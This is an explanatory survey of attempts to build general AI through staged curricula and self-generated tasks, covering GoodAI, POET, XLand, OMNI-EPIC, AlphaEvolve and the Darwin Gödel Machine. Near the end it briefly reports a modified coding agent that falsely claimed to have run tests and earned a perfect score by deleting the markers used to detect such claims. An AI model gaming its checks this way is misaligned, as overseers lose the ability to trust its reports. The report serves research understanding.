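GoodAI made the most explicit attempt to turn the argument for designed milestones into a research programme. Marek Rosa, who had made his money from computer games, founded it in 2014 with $10 million. In *GoodAI One Year Later*, Rosa (2016) argues that without a curriculum, an AI would waste time exploring areas that evolution and society have already explored, or that people know to be useless or dangerous.

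By then the company had 30 researchers. One group worked on the abilities that programmers would build in, and another, the School group, worked on the abilities that the machine would learn. Rosa and Feyereisl set out five stages and provisionally took the order of skills in their roadmap from Piaget.

| Stage | What the machine can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because nobody has written any code |
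| 1 | Use a few built-in abilities, such as reusing old skills to learn new ones |
| 2 | Use simple general skills and a simple language, copied from a teacher who corrects its mistakes |
| 3 | Reason, communicate fully with the teacher and explore usefully by itself |
| 4 | Perform as many tasks as most humans can, about as well |

GoodAI's *School for AI* describes lessons that would take place in a simulated visual world with simplified physics, also called the School for AI. It lists three things a good curriculum should minimize: the time the machine needs before it can learn by itself, the number of abilities people have to build in, and the effort of writing the curriculum. These aims conflict, because a programmer can build in fewer abilities by writing more lessons, and more careful lessons may save training time but take longer to write.

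The team soon had trouble telling the machine what a task was. Without a shared language, specifying even a simple exercise took a lot of time, so they decided to teach language early. But then they needed some other way to specify the language lessons.

Rosa and Feyereisl criticised their own plan at length. They feared that the lessons might require more supervision than people could provide. A curriculum could also teach the wrong approach. Parents teach children to walk because people can't fly, but a machine taught a method that works might never discover that it had a better option. Machines with different designs might learn most easily in different orders, so a single curriculum might suit few of them. Rosa and Feyereisl also planned to remove most direct rewards at the later stages, with no guarantee that the machine would go on doing anything sensible.

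GoodAI's standard for success was also unusually strict. A chess program that learns chess in isolation would not count as reaching the chess milestone, because it would not have built on earlier skills or prepared the machine for later ones. So GoodAI couldn't just collect the best existing program for each ability. Each solution had to work inside the same growing system, which also made it hard to give parts of the roadmap to outside researchers.

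### The test of gradual learning

In February 2017 GoodAI opened the first round of its General AI Challenge to the public. Entrants had to build an agent capable of gradual learning, which means using old skills to learn new ones faster, without losing the old ones.

The tasks consisted of exchanging characters. At each step the agent sent one byte, which can take 256 values, and received one byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1. It solved an example by getting enough positive rewards without a negative one in between, and then went on to another. After solving enough examples quickly in a row, it moved on to the next task. The agent received no signal when one task ended and another began.

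Feyereisl and colleagues also defined what it would mean for earlier lessons to help. Let *ϱ* be the number of steps an agent needs to solve a task. Gradual learning requires that

*ϱ*(task 3, after learning tasks 1 and 2) < *ϱ*(task 3, with no earlier lessons)

If a new agent needs 10,000 steps for the third task and an agent that has learned the first two needs 2,000, the earlier learning apparently saved 8,000 steps. A second test compares how quickly the agent solves task 2 before and after learning task 3. If it becomes much slower, it has forgotten too much. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledged that passing the first test does not prove that the agent is reusing skills. It might, for example, have learned only how the exchange of bytes works.

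The first condition is an experimentally testable version of the assumption behind every staged curriculum. Robots such as iCub met something like this condition for looking and reaching, but the Challenge required it of an agent whose designers had not seen the tasks.

*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that over 500 people from 56 countries registered for the challenge. Thirteen submitted entries, eight of which included a working agent. GoodAI tested the agents on a secret curriculum similar to the public one, so that nobody could succeed by building the answers into an agent.

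None of the agents completed all the tasks. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best one completed almost 25% of them. Some spent their entire 24 hours of computing time on the first task. The judges awarded no performance prizes and chose no winner for the best idea, but they divided $7,000 among four finalists to encourage them.

This was a clear failure, but not all of it is evidence against gradual learning. GoodAI concluded that the byte interface had caused unnecessary technical difficulties and that some early tasks had changed examples too quickly. GoodAI had also made the secret tasks considerably harder by adding a "scrambler" meant to encourage general solutions. The finalists were a former astronaut with a robotics company, a physicist, an academic working on automatic programming, and a software engineer who had spent about 150 hours of his spare time on his entry. They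 were capable, but we can't tell from 13 entries of this kind what the best-funded laboratories could have done.

GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018 and kept the unsolved tasks secret for that purpose. The repeat apparently never happened, since GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* describes only two rounds, this one and another about avoiding a dangerous race to build AI. It also mentions GoodAI had set aside $5 million for prizes.

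### From a list of skills to learning how to learn

In 2017, GoodAI released a roadmap that listed skills in order. The company said researchers couldn't start in the middle of the list, because each skill was a stepping stone to the next. In 2019, it was working on something quite different.

Rosa (2019), in *GoodAI*, recalls that the team began with only a vague idea of what its milestones should be. After trying many approaches, the team decided it wanted an agent that adapts quickly to new tasks, and began to ask whether a computer could find the building blocks of such an agent. This approach is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The team's design, Badger, consists of many small modules that exchange messages. All the modules follow the same rules, but each has its own memory.

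Training has two loops. In the inner loop, which corresponds to an agent's lifetime, the rules stay fixed and the modules adapt to a task by exchanging messages and changing their memories. The outer loop is meant to improve the rules over generations of agents, so that later agents adapt faster. It is a version of Turing's plan to build one child machine after another and see how well each learns.

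A reader of Rosa's blog objected that people would still have to specify what such a system should optimise. Rosa agreed that the outer loop needs a score, and said that their score was the time an agent takes to adapt to new tasks. He hoped the modules would develop further goals of their own. So the designer no longer has to list the skills but still has to choose the tasks the agents practise adapting to.

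GoodAI (2021) also identified a basic limit of the company's earlier plan, arguing that any curriculum with a fixed set of tasks will eventually run out of tasks, or at least of tasks that are usefully difficult for the learner. The company now wanted agents that invent their own goals in a world that can keep becoming more complex.

That criticism applies to a machine that has nearly finished its curriculum, but no agent in GoodAI's Challenge got much more than a quarter of the way through. The more immediate problem was that agents couldn't learn the lessons they already had, and Badger didn't solve it. Rosa called Badger's first versions very basic demonstrations on toy tasks. GoodAI's *Trainability of Badger* later examined why a small version stopped improving for long periods while learning a guessing game. The main cause was symmetry between the modules, which all follow the same rules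 and have to learn to behave differently before they can divide up the work.

The company had replaced its planned sequence of skills with a search for a better learner, but that search also had not moved beyond toy problems. Rosa now says he focuses on computer games, their characters, and autonomous agents such as drone swarms.

### Aiming for an 18-month-old

In 2018 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced a programme called Machine Common Sense. One part aimed to build systems that learn about objects, places and other agents from experience, matching infants' abilities in steps up to the level of an 18-month-old. Another aimed to answer common-sense questions by learning from text on the web.

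Psychologists were involved from the start, so some of the tests closely resembled experiments with babies. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Gala Stojnić, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues showed the same kinds of animation to 11-month-old infants and to neural networks. In one animation, a simple shape repeatedly moves towards one of two objects, and then the objects change places. The infants expected the shape to go to the same object in its new place. They also expected it to take an efficient route to its goal. The networks did not capture these expectations.

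The networks were fairly small and had learned from similar animations, so we can't infer from the result what larger or differently trained models can do. But because the researchers also ran the test on babies, it was more informative than asking whether a machine behaves "like a baby".

Robots supported by the programme did better, though they didn't learn skills in the order infants do. In *RMA* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. The real robot could then walk on sand, mud and steps, and adjust to unfamiliar ground in a fraction of a second. The training used a mild curriculum. Heavy penalties for wasteful movement at the start taught the robot to stand still, so the penalties began small and increased over time. This is closer to Gomez and Miikkulainen's method of starting with slower prey than to a list of milestones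 from child psychology.

Neither result amounts to a machine with the common sense of an 18-month-old. But the programme produced carefully designed tests that researchers can use to find out which of an infant's abilities a machine lacks.

Others have since applied infant tests to much larger models. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 models that handle both pictures and text on 12 concepts from developmental psychology, such as the idea that hidden objects still exist. The models did worse on abilities that children acquire early than on more advanced ones, and making the models larger helped less with the early abilities. Newer models may have improved, and a model can fail a picture puzzle for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. But if the finding is roughly right, a machine can acquire many of a child's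 later abilities without first mastering the earlier ones.

Yujia Peng and colleagues in Beijing use developmental ideas to measure general intelligence. Their Tong test, published in 2024, describes five levels of milestones in a simulated world where a machine has to deal with both objects and people. The test could reveal gaps that a written exam misses, but it doesn't include a method for training a machine from one level to the next.

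### Why the projects stalled

One reason is that the stages often suited only one machine. iCub's sequence and Cog's skills each depended on that robot's particular eyes, neck and arms. Adams and colleagues complained that nearly every project to give an AI a body had built one that was incompatible with the others and usually impossible to reproduce. Some robot football leagues avoided this by requiring teams to use the same commercial robot and change only its software, but football was too narrow a task. Without a shared robot, a new team had to rebuild the early stages before it could attempt a later one.

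Skills also transferred only between closely related tasks. Cog's eye movements helped it to point because the designers knew exactly how to convert an error in the image into a correction for the arm. Nobody knows a similar conversion from grasping objects to understanding stories. A general learner would have to find such connections itself, which the agents in GoodAI's Challenge failed to do. Feyereisl and colleagues also noted that most existing algorithms forgot old tasks when they learned new ones. The order of the stages hardly matters if a machine forgets the first while learning the second.

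Robots also gather experience slowly. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported using up to 14 robot arms for two months to collect about 800,000 grasp attempts. Kumar and colleagues' walking controller practised for 1.2 billion simulated steps in about a day. Simulation removes much of the delay, but someone has to build a world with enough in it to learn. GoodAI wanted an artificial world that would keep producing new tasks, as the real world does, using a tiny fraction of the computation. It was still looking for one in 2021.

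The most basic reason was probably that the learning methods were too limited. A curriculum helps only if the pupil can learn from it. Some agents in the Challenge couldn't get past the first task in 24 hours, so the quality of the later lessons made no difference to them. Early robots such as iCub learned by storing links between positions, which works well for aiming an arm but not for learning grammar or arithmetic.

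These reasons reinforced one another. A weak learner needs smaller steps, so the team has to design more of them by hand, and the steps then fit that team's learner even more closely. Rosa said GoodAI's main bottleneck was the number of hypotheses it had to develop and test, and proposed hiring ten more researchers. Each hypothesis about the right order of lessons required a new round of building and training, and a small company could test only a few.

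### An idea nobody has properly tried?

Supporters of the developmental approach can reply that these results are evidence against the learners of the time, and that nobody has combined a long developmental curriculum with today's learners and budgets. It would be unfair to treat GoodAI's work as a full test of the idea, since GoodAI began with $10 million and a few dozen people. Its top prize for an agent that could finish the whole Challenge was $15,000, although Rosa and Feyereisl had originally proposed a prize of millions.

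Some evidence suggests that the learner was the problem. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. For a set of everyday words, the network could pick the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It is a much better learner than the ones available to the builders of Cog. However, the researchers gave it the recordings without any planned stages, so the result also suggests that a good learner may need less of a curriculum.

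In the experiments described earlier, networks that received a graded error on every example gained little from a curriculum, while searches that received almost no reward gained a great deal. A stronger learner could therefore make a developmental curriculum more workable but also less necessary. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. Stages are most likely to help when success is rare at first, as in controlling a hand or carrying out a long plan.

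A fair test would also be hard to arrange. If a large pretrained model succeeded on GoodAI's curriculum, researchers couldn't attribute much of its success to the stages, because it would already have learned about grammar, objects and people from its pretraining data. They would have to start with an untrained modern network and train one copy in stages and another on the same tasks in random order, with equal computation and equally careful tuning. Then they could measure *ϱ* for both on tasks that neither had seen.

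## Can a system produce its own milestones?

The main alternative to a planned curriculum is to give the system a rule for choosing or inventing its next task. The designer then has to get one rule right instead of a long list of lessons.

### A robot that follows its own progress

An early system of this kind ran on a robot dog. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) gave two reasons for not planning the robot's lessons by hand. A robot that keeps learning would eventually need thousands of tasks, and someone would have to write easier versions and a separate reward for each. People are also bad at guessing what will be easy for a machine, so a lesson meant as an introduction may be harder than the real task.

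They wanted the robot to explore out of something like curiosity, but curiosity is hard to define in a way that works. A robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst may keep running into a wall, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce. A robot that earns a reward whenever its prediction errors fall can collect rewards without learning anything, by switching from a difficult activity to an easy one.

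The solution was to track errors separately for each kind of situation. Before every action, the robot predicts what its sensors will register afterwards. As it gathers experience, it divides the possible combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, and keeps a list of its prediction errors in each. The reward for an action in a region is

reward = (average error *τ* predictions ago) − (average error now)

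where each average covers about 25 predictions in that region and *τ* is typically 15. If the robot's average error in predicting what happens when it bites falls from 0.40 to 0.25, it earns 0.15. If its error at the wall stays at 0.90, it earns nothing, and the same is true of an activity it has mastered, where the error stays at 0.01. The robot therefore prefers whatever it is currently getting better at predicting.

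Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that made sounds near a toy. Depending on the pitch, the toy moved at random, stood still or jumped to the robot. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be. This was impossible when the toy moved at random and very easy when it jumped, since the distance was always about zero. When the toy stood still, the distance depended on how fast the robot turned each wheel. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, then switched to making it stand still. Across 100 repetitions of the experiment, it learned to predict the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose its actions at random.

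The robot dog, a Sony AIBO, sat on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, but it had no information about which movement suited which toy. In one run, it went through a series of stages that nobody had programmed. It started with random actions, then mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, and then it hit out in all directions. After spending some time looking at and around one of the toys, it learned to bite the right toy and later to hit the other one.

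All 200 simulated runs included a period of successful biting and 78% included a period of successful hitting, but only 34% went through the full sequence from looking, to badly aimed bites and blows, to well-aimed ones. The order was therefore a tendency with many exceptions, and it partly reflected the designers' choices. Looking around involves two adjustable numbers, biting three and hitting four, and the robot usually concentrated on biting before hitting. The designers also supplied the movements, sensors and toys. Once a robot can predict everything on the mat, it gets no more reward there.

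Rewarding a robot for better predictions doesn't necessarily make it more capable. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, a survey, calls such rewards knowledge-based because they depend on how well the robot can model its surroundings. Other researchers use competence-based rewards, which a robot receives for getting better at reaching goals.

### Leaving the design of AI to an algorithm

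The computer scientist Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the food-and-poison experiment, wanted to automate much more than a robot's choice of activity. His paper *AI-GAs* (2019) calls what most AI researchers do the "manual" path to general intelligence. Researchers on this path first have to find all the necessary parts, such as types of memory, ways of exploring and methods for avoiding forgetting. Clune lists dozens of candidates and suspects that many more are undiscovered. Researchers then have to combine the parts, but a version of one part may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest. Thirty parts with just two versions each would give over a billion combinations. The most ambitious projects he mentions had combined between about six and thirteen parts.

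His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would start simply and learn how to produce general intelligence. It rests on three "pillars":

1. The algorithm searches for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect.
2. It learns the learning method as well, so that the network gets better at picking up new tasks.
3. It generates the environments in which the network learns, including the rewards.

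Clune considers the third the hardest and least studied. It would replace the hand-written list of milestones.

Clune gives two main reasons for thinking this could work. The first is the history of computer vision. Researchers initially wrote programs by hand, then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything, which worked better. He expects the design of learning systems to change in the same way. The second is that evolution is an algorithm of this kind and has already succeeded once. Because evolution needed so much computation, he describes the research problem as finding what made it productive and reproducing that without "a planet-sized computer".

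Clune also rejects Legg's proposal to select directly for intelligence. He repeats Stanley and Lehman's example that nobody could breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests, since they would all score zero. Legg's easy early tests would help distinguish between weak candidates, but they would not address Clune's other worry, that selecting for the score will lead the search into a dead end. He therefore prefers open-ended search, which has no fixed final goal and is meant to keep producing new and more complex results. He expects general intelligence to appear eventually as a solution to some of the challenges, and thinks we will recognise it when we see it.

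Clune thinks his path is more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. He thinks manual methods will probably produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. He also says he doesn't know what an algorithm that generates environments should be rewarded for. This is a large gap in the plan, because that reward determines which milestones the system will produce.

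One of his experiments suggests that the best training material may be something no person would write. He and his colleagues trained one network to generate images that would teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits, although people couldn't recognise them as digits or anything else. But here the researchers had chosen the final goal and could measure exactly how well the second network did.

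### Obstacle courses with descendants

Clune's main evidence for the third pillar was an algorithm called POET. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used it to generate obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker while training networks to cross them. Each network had only about 2,800 parameters and learned by an evolution strategy like the one Qiu and colleagues later applied to language models.

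POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network, and repeats the following steps:

1. It trains every network a little further on its own course. A network scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if the walker falls.
2. When a network scores at least 200 on its course, that course can have offspring. POET copies it and makes small random changes, such as widening the gaps or lowering the stumps.
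3. It tests networks on the new courses and discards those that are too hard or too easy, keeping only courses on which the score is between 50 and 300.
4. Among the rest, it gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
5. At regular intervals, it tries every network on every other course. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy of it takes over.
6. It keeps up to 20 courses at a time and removes the oldest to make room.

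The test in step 3 keeps the courses within reach, much as DAPO keeps only problems that a language model sometimes solves. Step 5 lets a skill learned on one course spread to others, including easier ones. In one run, the network on the flat course moved the walker in a crouch. A descendant of that network trained on a course with small stumps, where the crouching walker often stumbled, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied it back to the flat course and trained it further. After the same amount of training, the standing walker scored 349 and the crouching one 309. The crouching network never learned to stand when it trained only on the flat course for 3,000 rounds.

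A planned curriculum would probably have missed this, because its designer would have had no reason to teach the easiest task again after a harder one.

### How far a straight path gets

To test whether ordinary training could solve the same courses as POET, Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. A network succeeded if it reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The networks had typically learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoided the risk of falling.

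The more important comparison was with a planned curriculum. Wang and colleagues randomly selected 18 courses that POET had solved at three levels of difficulty. The thresholds for difficulty were gaps twice as wide, stumps 1.2 times as high and ground 4.5 times as rough as in a standard test for such walkers. A "challenging" course reached one of these thresholds, a "very challenging" course two, and an "extremely challenging" course all three.

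For each target, a new network started on flat ground. Whenever it scored 200, it moved to a slightly harder course, on which each kind of obstacle either stayed the same or grew by one step towards the target. Obstacles never grew larger than those in the target, and the network never returned to an earlier course. Each attempt could use as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses and networks leading to its own solution. There were five attempts per target, or 90 in total.

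| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Training directly on the target | Failed on all five courses tested |
| A sequence leading straight to the target | Often solved "challenging" targets, but failed on the two harder levels |
| POET without copying networks between courses | Solved no "extremely challenging" courses |
| Full POET | Solved courses at all three levels |

The sequences also ended further from their targets as the targets became harder. So gradual training worked much better than starting on the final course, but a straight path stopped working roughly when the task became very difficult.

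This is one of the few direct tests of a planned sequence against a self-generated one, but it favoured POET in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues chose the targets from among POET's successes. If they had named a difficult course in advance, POET might never have produced it, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a particular goal. Second, the comparison didn't count the computing used by POET's other branches. A run lasted up to 25,200 rounds with as many as 20 networks in training, or about 500,000 training steps, and took ten days on 256 processor cores. Although POET solved many courses this way, someone who wanted to solve only one would still have to run all the branches, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

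The planned sequences were also fairly simple. A fixed rule generated them, and no expert was there to notice that a walker was crouching and give it a reason to stand. The experiment shows that getting steadily closer to the target isn't enough, but it didn't test what a good teacher could do.

The run without copying is better evidence for POET's design because everything else stayed the same. In the full version, when POET tried other networks on a course, one of them replaced the current network roughly half the time. Without copying, each line of courses became something like a separate curriculum, and none reached the hardest level.

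### A world with 10⁴⁰ tasks

POET trained a separate network for each course, so no single network became general. A team at DeepMind wanted one agent that could handle tasks it had never seen. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the result, the Adaptive Agent (AdA).

AdA acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects. Each task has a goal and a set of rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close to each other, a purple cube might replace them. Some of the rules may be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory and can use what it found out.

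The system trained the agent's network on a huge number of tasks. The network then stayed fixed during testing, so the agent could improve only by remembering. These are the same two loops that GoodAI planned for Badger, but with a much larger network and far more tasks.

Most random XLand tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, so the system had to select which ones to use. Two selection methods strongly improved learning compared with random selection. One compared AdA's results on each new task with those of an agent that did nothing, and used the task only if the comparison suggested there was something to learn. The other estimated how far AdA fell short of the best possible result, and kept an archive of the tasks with the largest shortfalls. The tasks became more complex over time, although nobody had planned their order.

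After training, AdA adapted to new tasks written by people about as quickly as trained human players did. GoodAI had hoped to see this in its Challenge, and it is strong evidence that a system can choose a useful order of tasks by itself. But the comparison covers only XLand, where AdA had practised for vastly longer than the human players. AdA also spent its first four billion training steps copying the behaviour of a smaller network that had already learned the same kind of task.

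XLand has over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but a large number of combinations doesn't mean that there are many different things to learn. There are also about 10⁴⁰ ways to fill the 28 characters of Dawkins's line from *Hamlet*, and nearly all of them are gibberish. All of XLand's tasks involve moving around, handling objects and working out rules, so an agent could master every one of them without learning to read.

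### Asking a language model what is interesting

A wider range of tasks brings the opposite problem. A robot could spend forever learning to kick a ball to slightly different places, and would make measurable progress each time. Measures of learning progress and difficulty can't separate these tasks from worthwhile ones. Earlier researchers tried to write a formula for what makes a task interesting, but their systems learned to score well on uninteresting tasks.

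Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave the job to language models instead. A model trained on a large part of the internet has read a great many examples of what people find worthwhile. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads descriptions of some earlier tasks, both solved and failed, and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
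2. A language model writes the program for the task, including the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program contains errors, the model gets up to five chances to correct it.
3. A second check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. A robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, usually starting from what a robot learned on an earlier task.
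5. Another component judges whether the robot succeeded, and the task goes into the archive, marked as solved or failed.

POET could change only the sizes of a few obstacles, whereas OMNI-EPIC can generate new kinds of worlds. In principle, its programming language could describe any task a computer can simulate, but Faldor and colleagues limited it to one physics simulator and mainly used a simple robot with six possible actions. Like POET, OMNI-EPIC trained a separate agent for each task, so adding tasks to its archive did not produce one agent that could do them all.

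The language model's judgment also brings human knowledge back into the sequence, because even though nobody lists the milestones, they come from a model that has learned from people's books, games and lesson plans. This makes the system less like natural evolution and more like Picbreeder, where people chose which pictures to breed from. It probably saves an enormous amount of search, but it may also discard useful steps that a person wouldn't find interesting, such as the unrecognisable images used to train a network on digits.

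### Mutations that are not random

Language models can also propose changes to solutions in an evolutionary algorithm. They can now do some of the work of Turing's experimenter, who looks for the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a random mutation to fix it.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then selects some earlier versions and prompts a language model with them and their scores to produce an improved version. It runs the new version, stores it with its score, and repeats the process. It keeps a varied collection of programs, much as quality-diversity methods do.

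AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen had found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also improved a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models enough to cut the total training time by 1%.

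The language model accounts for only part of this. In tests on two kinds of problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, and also when it used only a smaller language model.

The combination works because a language model can use what it learned about programming and mathematics in pretraining to propose changes that might help, whereas random mutation uses no such knowledge. The model can also make ten related changes at once, so they don't have to occur separately by luck. But it may keep suggesting familiar ideas, which is one reason to maintain a varied collection.

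The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, applies the same idea to an agent that writes software. The agent examines its failures, proposes a change to its own program and then makes that change. The system tests the changed agent and keeps it in an archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so the improvements are in the instructions and tools around it, such as better ways to view and edit files.

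After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. As in Avida, some steps in the best agent's line of descent lowered the score. These scores are less reliable than they seemed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited in the main version of the benchmark had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same language model throughout, so exposure to the problems in training probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Its score on Polyglot, another set of programming problems, also rose, from 14% to 31%.

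AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both leave the language model unchanged. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) trained the model while it searched. Each scored attempt adjusts the model's parameters, so later proposals draw on earlier results. They reported new best results in mathematics, biology and writing fast programs for graphics processors, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Some of the gains were very small. The method improved the best known bound by about 0.01% on a problem about overlapping sets of numbers posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

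The laboratories' own measures suggest that AI now does a substantial part of AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, though people supervised the work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, but Help Net Security (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who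 had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

### What people still have to supply

All of these systems need someone to decide what kinds of task are possible and what counts as success. People chose the gaps and stumps in POET's courses, the coloured objects in XLand and the programs that score AlphaEvolve's suggestions. Unlike a planned curriculum, though, these systems don't require the designer to know the order of the milestones in advance. Wang and colleagues didn't know which courses would lead to the hardest ones until they ran POET. The designer still needs a space of tasks that contains the milestones and a test that can detect them.

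Choosing the space involves a trade-off. A narrow space soon runs out of things to learn. POET's obstacles had maximum sizes, so Wang and colleagues expected that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original version struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Competition between agents doesn't solve the problem. Clune points out that no amount of playing Go against itself will teach an agent to drive or write poetry.

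A very wide space has no such ceiling, but almost everything in it is worthless. Clune wants environments that could include anything an agent might learn from, and admits that searching among them might be too difficult. Faldor and colleagues describe the same danger, that a system could endlessly produce trivial, redundant or impossible tasks. A language model's judgment can remove many of these tasks, but we don't yet know whether a system that relies on it can keep producing new ones for years without repeating itself.

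The most impressive successes also depend on fast and reliable checking. A computer can count multiplications or time a program in seconds, so AlphaEvolve can test and discard thousands of bad ideas. Few abilities on a list of milestones towards general intelligence are as easy to check. For example, experts may have to spend weeks answering an agent's research question to find out whether it was worth asking, and they may disagree.

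Automatic checks can fail as well. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. They detected false claims with markers in the agents' records, and one modified agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

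## Did large language models take a different shortcut?

AlphaEvolve, OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine all rely for ideas on large language models, which are also the most general AI systems so far. Developers trained these models to predict text, and the models gained many abilities as a result. The developers never planned a series of abilities leading from reflexes to reasoning.

### How developers make a language model

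In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of words that people have written and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Developers choose and clean the text, but they don't have to list the abilities the model should learn. The model acquires abilities that help it predict. For example, it's easier to predict the answer to a sum if you can add, and a character's reply if you can keep track of what she has heard.

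Dawkins's program scored strings against a finished line. Engineers can't score a half-built intelligence against a finished one in the same way, but pretraining scores a model's predictions against an enormous amount of text written by people, who are already intelligent. Unlike Dawkins's program, the model also has to do well on new text, so it can't succeed just by storing the answers.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how to make it more useful. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to write answers that the second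 rated highly. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason this way.

### How general the models are

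Current models have a wide range of abilities, which general intelligence requires. The same model can write software, explain a contract and prove theorems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

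It also requires coping with unfamiliar tasks, which ARC-AGI-3 tests with small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. This resembles the video game scenario that researchers put on their map of human-level AI in 2009. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later reported scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

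On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory). That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. But people take notes too, so it's debatable whether memory software is outside help or part of the system.

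Another dispute is about learning that lasts. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out during a conversation stays in its context, the text it is currently working with, and is lost afterwards unless other software saves it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the contrast between parameters and context in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work. Patel estimated that Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each training token. Each token in its context takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than knowledge, but they fit Karpathy's description of the parameters as a hazy recollection and the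 context as working memory.

### A crude substitute for evolution

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of its birth, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers don't know how to repeat evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy thinks this also gives the network a lot of built-in knowledge and ability as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

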